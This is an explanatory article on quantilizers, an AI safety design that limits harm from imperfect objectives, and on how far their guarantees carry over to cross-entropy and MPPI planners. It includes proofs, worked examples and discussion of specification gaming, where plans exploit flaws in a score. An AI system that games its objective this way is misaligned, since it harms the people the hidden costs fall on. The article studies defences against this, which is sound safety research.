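# Which safety guarantees of quantilizers carry over to cross-entropy and MPPI planners

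## How quantilizers, the cross-entropy method and MPPI choose a plan

A quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of a trusted range of options, whereas an ordinary optimizer picks the single best. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed it in a 2016 paper to limit the unforeseen harm that a powerful program can do when its objective leaves out something people care about. The cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) come from the engineering of controllers for robots and vehicles. They also draw a large batch of candidate plans at random and favour the ones that score well. Taylor proved limits on the expected harm from using a quantilizer. Whether anything similar holds for CEM and MPPI depends on their exact steps.

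### Planning by sampling

A plan is a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, for instance the steering and throttle commands of a car for each of the next hundred control steps. A planner that works by sampling runs through one loop:

1. Draw a batch of plans at random.
2. Run each plan through a model of the system, which predicts the states that would follow.
3. Give each plan, as a whole, a score.
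4. Turn the scored batch into a single plan.
5. Execute only the first action of that plan.
6. Observe the new state and go back to step 1.

Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. Steps 5 and 6 together are replanning. Papers on CEM and MPPI usually describe minimizing a cost, which is the score with its sign reversed.

*An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control* (Wagener, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that the planner saves computation by optimizing a simple plan over a horizon just long enough for a sensible decision now, and that frequent replanning compensates for model errors. Consecutive planning problems share all their actions except the first and the last, so the planner can shift the previous plan forward by one step and use it as the starting point for the next.

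Sampling needs no gradients, so the method still works when the score jumps, for example at a collision. But it requires a lot of computation. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used sampling to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. They drew 1,200 plans of 2.5 seconds each, forty times a second. This took about 4.8 million queries to the vehicle model every second, and they ran the samples in parallel on a graphics processor.

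### The quantilizer

Taylor defined quantilizers over actions, and a plan counts as one action in her sense if the agent scores and executes it as a whole. A quantilizer needs a fraction q between 0 and 1 and a base distribution, which assigns every plan a probability before the agent considers any scores.

1. Rank all plans by score.
2. Go down the ranking from the top until the base probabilities of the plans add up to q.
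3. Divide the base probability of each of these plans by q, and set the probability of every other plan to zero.
4. Draw one plan from the resulting distribution and execute it.

A plan may straddle the cut-off in step 2. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses a formal definition, adapted from Taylor, that gives such a plan only the probability left over after the higher-scoring plans. Suppose plans X, Y and Z have base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Z scores highest and X lowest, and q is 0.4. Z gets 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Only 0.2 of Y's 0.3 fits under the cut-off, so Y also gets 0.5, and X gets nothing. With q = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring plan with nonzero base probability.

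A quantilizer's behavior depends largely on its base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's article, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. It also states that a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of the base distribution has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution itself.

A practical quantilizer has to sample plans because nobody can rank every possible one. The discussion under *Explained simply quantilizers* describes training a model to imitate people or experts whose behaviour seems safe, drawing a batch of proposals from the model, and picking one uniformly at random from the top x per cent of the batch.

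### Two measures of distance from the base distribution

The maximum density ratio is one of two measures of how far a new distribution over plans has moved from the base distribution. It is the largest factor by which the new distribution makes any plan more likely. In the example with X, Y and Z, the quantilizer multiplies the probability of Z by 2.5 and that of Y by about 1.67, and reduces that of X to zero. The maximum density ratio is therefore 2.5, which is 1/q. As Carey notes, a quantilizer's ratio can never exceed 1/q, because the quantilizer at most divides a plan's probability by q.

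The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) averages where the density ratio takes a maximum. For a new distribution r and a base distribution p it is

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(plan) × ln[ r(plan) / p(plan) ],

the average, under r, of the logarithm of the density ratio. For X, Y and Z it comes to 0.5 × ln 2.5 + 0.5 × ln 1.67, or about 0.71.

The KL divergence is an average of log density ratios, so it never exceeds the logarithm of the maximum density ratio. However, a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small maximum density ratio. Suppose the base distribution gives Z a probability of 0.001, and the new distribution raises it to 0.05 and shrinks X and Y in equal proportion. The maximum density ratio is 50, but the KL divergence is only 0.05 × ln 50 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.999), or about 0.15. This KL divergence is smaller than the quantilizer's, even though the maximum density ratio is twenty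 times as large. A plan that is rare under both distributions contributes little to the average, even if its probability has risen steeply.

### The cross-entropy method

CEM began as a way to estimate the probability of rare events. If an event happens once in a hundred thousand simulation runs, nearly all the runs in a plain simulation miss it. In the 1990s, Reuven Rubinstein proposed shifting the distribution of runs, round by round, towards the region where the event happens, and correcting for the shift afterwards. A very good solution to an optimization problem is also a rare event under random sampling, and *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, presents the method for both rare-event estimation and optimization.

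CEM planners usually use a Gaussian distribution over plans, with a mean plan and a covariance that sets the spread around it.

1. Draw N plans from the current Gaussian.
2. Predict their outcomes and score them.
3. Keep the k plans with the best scores, the elites.
4. Refit the Gaussian: the new mean is the average of the elites, and the new covariance is the covariance of the elites.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
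6. Execute the first action of the resulting plan, shift the mean forward by one step, and replan.

k/N is the elite fraction. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck, 2025) gives the best 10 samples out of 100 as an example. Wagener and colleagues used elite fractions as low as one in a thousand in an experiment on balancing a pole on a cart.

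The meaning of "the resulting plan" in step 6 varies between implementations. In *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues describe a standard version that executes the first action of the final mean, while their own variant, iCEM, executes the first action of the best elite plan. They also describe a common refinement of step 4 that blends the old mean with the elite average, because a handful of elites provides little evidence for estimating so many parameters. Walker and colleagues modified iCEM by replacing the random draws with precomputed, evenly spread samples. They tested the result on cart-pole and on driving an underpowered car up a hill, and report lower costs and smoother control than iCEM, mainly when the planner can use only a few samples.

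*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* is about noisy scoring, where the same plan can score differently on each trial, and has nothing to do with quantilizers despite the similar term in its title. When scoring is noisy, keeping a top percentage of plans favours those with a high quantile of their own scores over those with a high average.

### Model predictive path integral control

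MPPI grew out of path integral control, a branch of the theory of controlling noisy systems. The optimal controls come from a differential equation that is far too large to solve directly for most machines. For a certain class of systems, an exponential change of variable makes the equation linear. Its solution is then an average over randomly simulated trajectories, each weighted by an exponential of its cost, which a computer can approximate by sampling. That class requires the controls to enter the dynamics linearly, which rules out ground vehicles and neural-network models. Williams and colleagues derived the same averaging rule from information theory, without this requirement.

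The planner carries a nominal plan, its current best guess, from one step to the next.

1. Draw K sequences of Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance, and add each to the nominal plan.
2. Predict the outcomes and score the K plans.
3. Give plan i, with score sᵢ, the weight wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/λ).
4. Replace the nominal plan by the weighted average of the K plans.
5. Execute its first action, shift the rest forward by one step, fill in a new last action, and replan.

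The parameter λ is the temperature. Williams and colleagues call it the inverse temperature, but raising λ makes the weights more equal, as raising a temperature would. Only the best sample counts when λ is near zero, and all samples count almost equally when it is very large.

Williams and colleagues justify the exponential weighting by proving that, among all distributions over plans, the base distribution reweighted by exp(score/λ) maximizes the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the base distribution. A larger λ therefore penalizes moving away from the base more heavily.

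The planner draws its samples around the nominal plan, while the theory may centre the base distribution elsewhere, typically at zero control. To correct for the difference, Williams and colleagues add a term to each plan's cost that penalizes plans whose controls point in the same direction as the nominal plan's. They also let the user centre the base distribution anywhere from zero control to the nominal plan, and the correction vanishes when it is centred on the nominal plan. Their full implementation smooths the averaged plan before executing it. It also draws fewer than one per cent of the samples around zero control, so that the car can recover if a strong disturbance makes the nominal plan useless.

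### Ten plans, three choices

A made-up example compares the three procedures. A car is going straight, and the planner draws ten plans from a Gaussian centred on straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees in the steering angle. Each plan has many steps, but the table lists only its first steering angle, where positive angles steer left. The quantilizer uses q = 0.3 and treats the ten draws as equally likely, CEM keeps k = 3 elites, and MPPI uses λ = 2.

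| Plan | First steering angle | Score | Weight in the quantilizer and in CEM | Weight in MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12° | 10 | 1/3 | 0.433 |
| B | +8° | 9 | 1/3 | 0.263 |
| C | +7° | 8 | 1/3 | 0.159 |
| D | +16° | 6 | 0 | 0.059 |
| E | +3° | 5 | 0 | 0.036 |
| F | +1° | 4 | 0 | 0.022 |
| G | −2° | 3 | 0 | 0.013 |
| H | −5° | 2 | 0 | 0.008 |
| I | −9° | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| J | −14° | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |

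The quantilizer picks A, B or C at random, with equal probability, and executes it. CEM averages the same three plans, which gives a new mean of 9 degrees and a standard deviation of about 2.2. If it stops after this round, the standard version steers 9 degrees. If it continues, about 95 per cent of the next draws will fall between roughly 5 and 13 degrees. MPPI averages all ten plans with its own weights and steers 9.3 degrees. At a temperature of 0.1 it would steer 12 degrees, because A would get almost all the weight. At a temperature of 1,000 it would steer 1.7 degrees, the plain average of the ten.

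If plan A had scored 14 and everything else had stayed the same, the quantilizer and CEM would behave as before, because their weights depend only on the plans' ranking. In MPPI, the weight of A would rise from 0.43 to 0.85, and the steering angle would move to 11.3 degrees.

The example separates three objects that are easily confused in discussions of these methods: the base distribution, the selected distribution and the executed plan. The base distribution is the Gaussian centred on straight ahead, from which the ten plans were drawn. The selected distribution is a column of weights in the table, after selection or weighting but before the planner averages or refits. The executed plan is what the car does. The quantilizer draws this plan from the selected distribution. MPPI and the standard form of CEM execute an average, and the averages here, 9 and 9.3 degrees, are not among the ten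 plans. The iCEM variant always executes the best elite, which here is A.

Relative to ten equally likely draws, the weights of the quantilizer and CEM have a maximum density ratio of 3.3 and a KL divergence of 1.20. MPPI's weights have a higher maximum density ratio, 4.3, but a lower KL divergence, 0.79, so which selection stays closer to the base distribution depends on the measure. If plan A's score were 14, MPPI's maximum density ratio would rise to 8.5, while that of the other two would stay at 3.3.

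### One update rule with two weight functions

The table already suggests that CEM and MPPI are the same calculation with different weights, and Wagener and colleagues show it in general. Their planner passes the cost Cᵢ of each sampled plan through a utility function U, which equals 1 at zero cost and falls towards zero as the cost grows. It then normalizes the results and averages:

wᵢ = U(Cᵢ) / Σⱼ U(Cⱼ), new mean = Σᵢ wᵢ × planᵢ.

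If U is 1 for costs up to that of the worst elite and 0 above it, the new mean is the one CEM computes. If U(C) = exp(−C/λ), the new mean is the MPPI average. The general rule uses a step size to mix the new average with the old mean, and both methods correspond to a step size of one.

The cross-entropy method and MPPI both average plans for the same reason. Each defines a selected distribution, then finds the Gaussian that minimizes the KL divergence from the selected distribution to the Gaussian. If the covariance is fixed, that Gaussian's mean is the mean of the selected distribution.

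Wang, So and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence*, went further and connected the two weight functions by a continuous family. A plan with cost J, on a scale where zero is perfect, gets a weight proportional to

(1 − J/γ)^(1/(r−1)) if J is below the threshold γ, and zero otherwise.

The parameter r controls how a plan's weight falls as its cost approaches the threshold γ. A plan whose cost is half the threshold has a weight of 0.5 at r = 2 and 0.93 at r = 11. As r grows without limit, the weight of every plan below the threshold approaches 1, which gives the elite selection of CEM. The weights approach those of MPPI when r falls towards 1 and the threshold rises so that (r − 1) × γ stays equal to the temperature. For example, with a temperature of 2 and r = 1.1, the threshold is 20, and a plan of cost 2 gets a weight of 0.9 to the tenth power, or 0.349,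 compared with 0.368 under MPPI's exponential formula. Intermediate values of r give planners between the two methods, which ignore plans beyond the threshold and give cheaper plans below it more weight.

Williams and colleagues used the equivalence to compare the methods on their car, keeping their MPPI controller and changing only the routine that computes the weights. They consider exponential weighting more discriminating, because CEM gives every elite the same weight even when the elites' costs differ widely.

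The equivalence applies to the mean after a single round. Standard CEM also refits the covariance and usually runs several rounds before it acts, whereas MPPI in its usual form does not refit the covariance. Williams and colleagues had to turn off the covariance refit to make CEM usable on the car, because the sampling spread shrank quickly once the planner had found a good trajectory, and a trajectory that is good now can become catastrophic a few time steps later.

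## The quantilizer's guarantee and what it assumes

The hidden cost of a plan is the harm that its score leaves out. If a delivery robot's score counts only travel time, any scratches the robot makes on parked cars are a hidden cost. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans are harmful. However, the proof requires that hidden costs are never negative, and the bound is useful only if the base distribution's expected hidden cost is small.

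### The cost bound

Let p(a) be the base probability of plan a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its hidden cost. The quantilizer at most divides a plan's base probability by q, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every plan. Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) is zero or positive. Summing over all plans gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's.

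Suppose one in a thousand plans from the robot's base distribution scratches a car, and each scratch costs $2,000. The base distribution's expected hidden cost is then $2 per plan. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most $20 with q = 0.1 and at most $200 with q = 0.01. It reaches the $200 limit if squeezing past parked cars is a shortcut that scores so well that all the scratching plans fall in the top hundredth. They then make up one in ten of the plans there, and a tenth of $2,000 is $200. If scratching were unrelated to the score, the expected cost would stay at $2. Below q = 0.001 the limit exceeds $2,000, the cost when every plan scratches a car, so it no longer rules anything out.

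The bound limits the expected cost, so a single draw can still be a disaster. However, it also limits how likely a disaster is. If every disastrous plan has a cost of 1 and every other plan has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster, which is therefore at most 1/q times higher than under the base distribution. This holds for one choice, and the factor can compound over repeated choices.

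The converse also holds. Suppose a strategy r keeps its expected hidden cost within t times that of the base distribution p, whatever the hidden costs are. If the hidden cost is 1 on a single plan a and 0 on all others, then r(a) ≤ t × p(a). Since a could be any plan, the maximum density ratio of r is at most t. The maximum density ratio is therefore the smallest factor that any strategy, including CEM or MPPI, can guarantee. A small KL divergence does not ensure that this factor is small. In the earlier example, the KL divergence was only 0.15, but the expected value of a hidden cost confined to plan Z would grow fiftyfold.

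### Why no strategy under the same limit scores higher

Copying the base distribution gives the best possible cost bound, a factor of 1, but does not improve the score. Taylor's second result is that no strategy whose maximum density ratio is at most 1/q has a higher expected score than the q-quantilizer.

If the density ratio is at most 1/q, each plan a can have probability at most p(a)/q. The quantilizer maximizes expected score under this limit by giving the best plan as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

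For a proof, let s(a) be the score of plan a, m the score at the quantilizer's cut-off, and r any other strategy that respects the ceilings. Consider the product

[Q(a) − r(a)] × [s(a) − m].

For plans that score above m, Q(a) is at the ceiling, so neither factor is negative. For plans that score below m, Q(a) is zero, so neither factor is positive. For plans that score exactly m, the second factor is zero. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its sum over all plans. Because Q and r each sum to 1, the terms containing m cancel, leaving Σ Q(a) s(a) ≥ Σ r(a) s(a).

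The two results together give a way to choose q. If the designer knows only that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k, in the same units as the score, then the quantilizer's expected score minus its expected hidden cost is at least its expected score minus k/q. Carey concludes that the strategy with the best guarantee of this kind is always a quantilizer, though the best q varies from problem to problem.

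The guaranteed value can depend heavily on q. Suppose, for example, that the scores of plans from the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that k is 0.05. The top fraction q then has an average score of 10 − 5q, and the guaranteed value is 10 − 5q − 0.05/q. This is 4.95 for plain imitation (q = 1) and peaks at 9 when q = 0.1. It falls back to 4.95 at q = 0.01 and to about −40 at q = 0.001. If k were 5 or more, imitation would have the best guarantee. The same is true when the scores hardly differ, because moving away from the base distribution then gains almost nothing.

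### Plans that the base distribution never produces

The support of the base distribution is the set of plans to which it gives a nonzero probability. A strategy that ever acts outside the support has no bound on its expected hidden cost. Suppose it picks some plan a with probability 0.001, while p(a) = 0. The hidden cost of plan a contributes nothing to the base distribution's expected hidden cost, so no assumption about the base distribution limits it. It could be a million or a trillion, and a thousandth of it would be added to the strategy's expected hidden cost.

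Another difficulty is that steering angles and throttle commands vary continuously. Carey points out that as the number of possible plans approaches a continuum, the base probability of each one approaches zero, so any strategy that commits to a single plan can do unlimited harm. This includes algorithms that pick the plan with the highest weighted sum of score and resemblance to demonstrations. In 2019, every published mixture of optimization and imitation that Carey knew of was a variation on such a weighted sum.

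A strategy that always executes a single plan can have an arbitrarily large expected hidden cost, even when the base distribution is a Gaussian, which has every plan in its support. To show this, take a small region around the chosen plan, and let b be its base probability. Suppose every plan in the region has a hidden cost of k/b and all other plans have none. The base distribution's expected hidden cost is b × k/b = k, as the designer assumed, but always executing the chosen plan has a hidden cost of k/b. If b is one in a million, that is a million times k, and shrinking the region increases it further. A quantilizer is safe from this construction because it spreads its choice over plans with a total base probability of q.

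### Five properties to look for in other planners

A planner could share some of the quantilizer's useful properties and lack others. The comparison with CEM and MPPI uses these five:

- The expected hidden cost is at most a known multiple of the base distribution's.
- No strategy with the same maximum density ratio has a higher expected score.
- The choice depends only on how the scores rank the plans.
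- A single number moves the agent from imitation to maximization.
- The agent has no special reason to hand its decisions to a maximizer.

A quantilizer uses only the ranking of plans, which protects it against gross errors in the score. If a faulty vehicle model overestimates one plan's score a thousandfold, the plan moves to the top of the ranking, but its probability still cannot exceed p(a)/q. The single parameter q also sets the cost factor, so a designer who lowers q to get closer to maximization can calculate how much protection is left.

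An old objection to satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough, is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would easily produce a good enough result. MIRI replies that maximizing is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize, and that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under its base distribution. By the cost bound, if one in a million plans drawn from the base distribution hands control to a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in ten thousand times. The same reasoning applies to another of MIRI's examples, a system that reduces cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common. In both cases the protection comes from the base distribution, which would offer little protection against delegation if delegation were common in it.

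### Hidden benefits and limits on harm

The proof of the cost bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative. Carey examined what happens without this assumption, in a framework called the robust reward problem. In this framework, an action's true value is the sum of an explicit reward, which is the score available to the agent, and an implicit reward, which is unavailable to it. The implicit reward is the hidden cost with its sign reversed, and it can be either negative (a harm) or positive (a benefit).

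The agent's only evidence about the implicit reward is a distribution of actions from human demonstrations. The average implicit reward of these demonstrations is at least −k, which makes them k-adequate in Carey's terms. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions only if the demonstrations show it. A strategy's guarantee is its expected true value under the worst implicit reward for which the demonstrations are k-adequate.

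The table gives the guarantees for the earlier example, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 10 and k = 0.05. The numbers are calculated from Carey's theorems and their proofs.

| Possible hidden effects of a plan | Imitation | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit, any amount of harm | 4.95 | 9 | none |
| Benefit up to 1, any amount of harm | 4.95 | 0 | none |
| Any amount of benefit, harm up to 3 | 4.95 | 6.5 | 7 |
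| Any amount of benefit, harm up to 8 | 4.95 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Any amount of either | 4.95 | none | none |

The first row is Taylor's case. In the second row, allowing a hidden benefit of up to 1 per plan is enough to reduce the quantilizer's guarantee to zero. Suppose every plan in the top tenth does hidden harm of 9.5 and every other plan has a hidden benefit of 1. The average hidden effect is −0.95 + 0.90 = −0.05, so the demonstrations look almost harmless. But the quantilizer picks only from the top tenth, where the harm of 9.5 cancels the average score of 9.5. If hidden benefits can reach c, the expected hidden loss under Carey's version of the bound can be as high as k/q + c(1 − q)/q. Quantilizers still offer the best guarantee in this case, but the best q is a more cautious 0.46 or so, which guarantees about 6.4.

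If harm has a ceiling and benefits do not, the quantilizer loses its advantage. In the worst case, every plan in the top fraction does the maximum harm, and a large enough benefit lies among the plans that the quantilizer never picks. The quantilizer then suffers the full harm, as a maximizer would, but has a lower score. The maximizer guarantees the highest score minus the ceiling on harm, and imitation guarantees its average score minus k. Which is better depends on the ceiling, as the third and fourth rows show. Carey states the theorem as if no strategy could beat either guarantee. The proof establishes only that no strategy beats the larger one, but this is enough to rule out any advantage for a quantilizer with q between 0 and 1.

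A ceiling on every plan's hidden harm can favour the maximizer even when there are no hidden benefits. In the example, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 9 and the maximizer guarantees 10 minus the ceiling, so the maximizer has the better guarantee if the ceiling is below 1 unit. This may well describe a small car on a closed track, where the worst outcome is a wrecked car.

When neither harm nor benefit has a limit, only exact imitation of the demonstrations is guaranteed to be safe, because any other strategy picks some plan more often than the demonstrations do and another less often. Suppose the demonstrations choose between two plans by tossing a fair coin, and a strategy picks the first with probability 0.51. If the first plan does hidden harm of a million and the second has a hidden benefit of a million, the demonstrations average zero, but the strategy loses an average of 20,000 per choice.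 Larger harms and benefits can make this loss arbitrarily large. Quantilizers can still do well without a guarantee, and in Carey's experiments they outperformed maximizers even on tasks with no limit on either harm or benefit.

All of these failures depend on hidden benefits cancelling hidden harms in the average. Another short derivation suggests a stricter test for the base distribution. Let h be the expected harm of a plan under the base distribution, with no credit for benefits. Harm counted this way is never negative, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most h/q. Its expected net loss cannot exceed its expected harm, so it is also at most h/q, however large the hidden benefits are. The bound therefore holds in every row of the table if the designer can show that h is small. That is harder to show, because a record of how well the demonstrations turned out on average gives only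 the net figure. MIRI mentions the same weakness when it notes that quantilizers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### When the top fraction is mediocre or wholly bad

A quantilizer can perform badly even if all the assumptions hold, because the cost bound does not ensure that any particular q is a good choice. For example, a thousand equally likely plans might include 900 ordinary ones that score 1, 90 good ones that score 8, and ten that score 10 by exploiting a flaw in the score. Those ten each have a hidden cost of 20, and the rest have none.

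| q | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Score minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.2 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 2.44 | 0.4 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

At q = 0.5, the top fraction is mostly ordinary plans, so the quantilizer does little better than imitation. At q = 0.01, the top fraction contains only exploits. The quantilizer works well only between these values, and the designer cannot find that range without some idea of how common good plans and exploits are.

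The cost bound still limits how bad the top fraction can be when every plan in it is bad. If each of those plans has a hidden cost of at least some amount, the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at least q times that amount. In this example that expected cost is 0.2, so the plans in the top hundredth cannot all have hidden costs above 20, and each has a hidden cost of exactly 20.

The situation is worse when every high-scoring plan has a high hidden cost. If the example lacked its ninety good plans, any q low enough to raise the score much would also select mostly exploits. The problem would then be the score itself, and no method that ranks plans by it could do well.

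One alternative design draws from all plans whose scores are within some percentage of the best score. It is less likely than a quantilizer to include mediocre plans, but more likely to select only harmful ones. With a margin of 20 per cent, it would pick from the same hundred plans as a quantilizer at q = 0.1, which include both the good plans and the exploits. With a margin of 10 per cent, it would pick only exploits.

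Another idea, which Alex Altair raised in 2023 in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, is to discard the very top of the ranking. Without the top hundredth, the 0.1-quantilizer in the example would pick only good plans. People who replied accept this for tasks such as stacking blocks, if the designer has reason to think that most disasters lie above the 99.99th percentile and that plans at the 99th are good enough. A designer who knew the exact distribution of the score's errors could calculate the best percentile and always pick the plan there, but small mistakes about that distribution can sometimes change the result a lot. Trimming prevents any harm from the discarded plans but slightly weakens the general guarantee. The remaining plans have a total base probability of 0.09, so the limit on expected harm rises from 10 times the base distribution's expected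 harm to 1/0.09, or about 11.1, times.

*MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in tasks with many steps, lists quantilization among the alternatives to its own method and gives its shortcoming as that it is difficult to assess what is "good enough". GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A designer can make q easier to choose by setting a modest goal. Suppose the task is to make one paperclip, the machinery is ready, and a second paperclip earns nothing. People can then see at least one safe plan that reaches the highest possible score, and many slight variations of it are probably safe too. If the base distribution makes such plans much more common than harmful ones with the same score, most of the top fraction will be safe.

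## The view that one round of elite selection is already quantilization

A practical quantilizer cannot rank every possible plan, so it might draw 500, keep the best 50 and execute one of those at random. CEM also begins by drawing N plans and keeping the best k. On this view, one round of CEM without the refit is already a quantilizer with q = k/N, and Carey has remarked on the rediscovery of quantilization in planning. Standard CEM then refits and often executes an average, so the view covers only a stripped-down planner. The case for that planner is strong because the cost bound holds exactly for a finite batch.

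### A bound that comes from counting draws

To derive the bound, suppose a planner draws N plans independently from the base distribution, keeps k of them by any rule, and executes one of the k uniformly at random. Let S be any set of plans, such as all those that scratch a parked car, and let p(S) be its probability under the base distribution.

1. Each draw lands in S with probability p(S), so a batch contains N × p(S) plans from S on average.
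2. The number of kept plans in S cannot exceed the number of draws in S.
3. For a given batch, the chance of executing a plan in S is the number of kept plans in S divided by k. It is therefore at most the number of draws in S divided by k.
4. Averaging over all batches gives

P(executed plan is in S) ≤ (N/k) × p(S).

The same counting argument bounds hidden costs. Because hidden costs are never negative, the total for the kept plans cannot exceed the total for the whole batch, whose expected value is N times the base distribution's expected hidden cost. Dividing by k shows that the executed plan's expected hidden cost is at most N/k times the base distribution's.

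*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ran CEM on the parameters of a control policy with N = 500 and k = 50, which gives a factor of 10. In the delivery robot example, where one plan in a thousand does $2,000 of damage, this factor limits the expected hidden cost to $20. If the planner instead executes the single best plan of the 500, then k = 1, the factor is 500, and the limit is $1,000.

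The expected cost can come close to both limits. If scratching plans always scored best, the planner that picks among 50 elites would reach the $20 limit almost exactly. The planner that executes the best of 500 would scratch a car whenever the batch contained at least one scratching plan, which happens in 39 per cent of batches, so its expected cost would be $787.

The k in the bound is the number of plans from which the planner randomly picks the one it executes. A planner that selects 50 elites but always executes the best of them has k = 1 and therefore a factor of 500.

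### Why the scores can be wrong

The derivation does not depend on what the score measures or how accurate it is. Even if the score measured harm, so that the planner kept the 50 most harmful plans of every batch, the factor would still be at most 10. The planner can only keep plans it has drawn, and harmful plans are as rare in the batch as they are under the base distribution.

The designer must fix N and k before seeing the batch. A quantilizer could instead estimate the score that marks the top tenth of plans, then draw until a plan exceeds it. If one plan in ten exceeds that threshold, the factor is 10. If the estimate is bad and only one plan in a million exceeds it, the planner draws about a million plans before finding one, and the factor is a million. Fixing the batch size prevents this because the factor can then never exceed N.

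The batch size therefore affects safety as well as computing time. If a team buys faster hardware and goes from 500 samples to 5,000 while still executing the best one, the factor rises tenfold, even though the score and the base distribution haven't changed.

### What carries over exactly and what only roughly

Besides the cost bound, two useful properties of the quantilizer carry over fully. The planner's choice depends only on how the scores rank the plans in the batch. The planner also has no particular tendency to delegate to a maximizer, because the N/k bound limits the chance that it chooses such a plan.

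The planner loses a little expected score because it has to estimate the cut-off from the batch. By chance, some batches contain 60 plans from the true top tenth and others only 40. When there are only 40, ten of the 50 elites come from below the top tenth. The table shows how many times more likely the planner is to produce a given plan than the base distribution is, depending on the share of base probability that scores higher. Each entry is N/k times the chance that fewer than k of the other N − 1 draws score higher, assuming no ties.

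| Share of base probability that scores higher | Exact quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 500 draws, 50 elites |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10.0 |
| 8% | 10 | 9.4 |
| 9% | 10 | 7.7 |
| 11% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 12% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 15% | 0 | below 0.01 |

About 95 per cent of the executed plans come from the true top tenth. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the expected score is 9.49, against 9.50 for the exact quantilizer. The optimality result therefore holds approximately, and the gap shrinks as the batch grows. The approximation is rougher when k = 1, because the best of 500 draws is in the true top 0.2 per cent only 63 per cent of the time. With evenly spread scores, though, this lowers the expected score just from 9.99 to 9.98.

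Lowering the elite fraction also moves the planner from imitation toward maximization, but not all the way. With k = N, the planner reproduces the base distribution exactly. With k = 1, it picks the best of N draws, which may be far from the best possible plan.

### When luck decides the ranking

So far each plan has had one fixed score. But many planners score a plan by simulating it in a stochastic model, which makes the score noisy. The planner in *Sample-efficient reinforcement learning using deep Gaussian processes* (2020), for example, receives noisy observations of the reward for each action sequence it samples.

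Goschin, Weinstein and Littman showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that in such settings CEM does not maximize the expected score. In a made-up example, plan A always scores 5, while plan B scores 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 3. The base distribution draws each plan half the time. Of 500 draws, about 250 are of plan B, and about 75 of these score 10. If the planner keeps 50 elites, all will be runs of B that scored 10. The planner then executes B and averages 3, whereas copying the base distribution would have averaged 4.

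With 200 elites, however, all 75 lucky runs of B qualify and runs of A fill the other 125 places, so B's share falls from a half to 0.375. If the planner refits and repeats, B's share shrinks by a quarter each round and the planner converges on A. An elite fraction of 0.1 favours the plan with the higher 90th percentile score, which is B, with 10 against A's 5. An elite fraction of 0.4 favours the plan with the higher 60th percentile score, which is A, with 5 against B's 0.

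*Cross-Entropy method: convergence issues for extended implementation* gives an example in which elite selection also loses information because of luck. A variable x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent observes x and chooses d as 0 or 1, and the payoff is 2x + d. The agent should always choose d = 1, for an average payoff of 2. CEM draws 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all of which have x = 1 and d = 1, because only that combination gives a payoff of 3. None of the elites has x = 0, so the agent doesn't learn what to do in that case and keeps choosing at random. Its average payoff is 7/4, halfway between the 3/2 of random choice and the optimum.

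The word "quantile" means something different in each of these settings. A quantilizer's cut-off is a quantile of scores across different plans. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman consider a quantile of one plan's scores across repeated trials. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) covers a family of search methods that includes a form of CEM. It uses a quantile of scores across the current sampling distribution and proves that this quantile improves monotonically during the search if the step size is small enough.

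The cost bound still holds when scores are noisy, because it applies to any selection rule. In the made-up case, selection doubles B's probability, well within the tenfold increase the bound allows. But the optimality result fails. With q = 0.1, an exact quantilizer that ranked plans by expected score would always pick A, while the planner has a lower expected score and a higher risk than plain imitation.

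### Two ways to repair the ranking

Goschin, Weinstein and Littman proposed Proportional CE, a variant that effectively optimizes the expected value. They tested it on variants of established noisy environments and report that it can replace CEM and improve the solutions. Goschin's doctoral thesis, *Stochastic dilemmas* (2014), also supports the quantile result with experiments in planning and reinforcement learning.

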